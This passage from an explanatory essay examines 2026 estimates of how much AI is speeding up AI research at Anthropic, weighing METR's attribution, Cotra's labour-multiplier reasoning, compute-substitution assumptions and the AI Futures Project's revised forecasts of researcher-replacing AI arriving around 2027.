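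*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

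If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, supposes that compute and software used to contribute one unit of progress each a year. If total progress doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, software must contribute three. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra assumes that software progress has sped up by a factor of 2 to 3. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally and σ is 1, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so this speedup requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

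Cotra's calculation assumes an answer to the compute objection by setting σ to 1, but METR's result can be used to test the objection. If σ were 0.5 with equal weights, no amount of AI labour could make software progress three times as fast, because the speed-up is capped at 2. At 0.8, a threefold speed-up would take about 14 times as much labour. A real doubling of overall progress, caused mainly by AI, would therefore be evidence against the lowest values of σ, if compute for experiments had also stayed on its earlier trend. The evidence is weak, however, because METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 instead of 2. Software progress would then be only about 1.6 times as fast as before, which is possible even with σ at 0.5.

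A faster pace of progress does not show that r is above 1. Adding a large number of AI researchers would speed up progress for a while even if r were 0.7. After that, the pace would keep rising without more chips only if r were above 1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as having seen no strong diminishing returns so far. But Anthropic's growing stock of chips may have helped to prevent them.

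The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, changed its forecasts sharply in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

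They reached this forecast in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement, without further acceleration, gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 gives a median date of February 2027, or later if the runs must also match an estimated effect of 1.2 in May 2026. These methods share much of the same evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support for the forecast than it appears. The forecasts also assume that companies keep adding chips, rather than working with a fixed stock.

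The estimates had been much lower in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) based its forecast partly on how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo's median estimate was a factor of 2, and the AI Futures Project also cited a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI made AI research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive. Less than three months later, Cotra gave a figure of about 10 for roughly the same quantity. AI may have improved a great deal in that time, but a gap this large suggests that at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.
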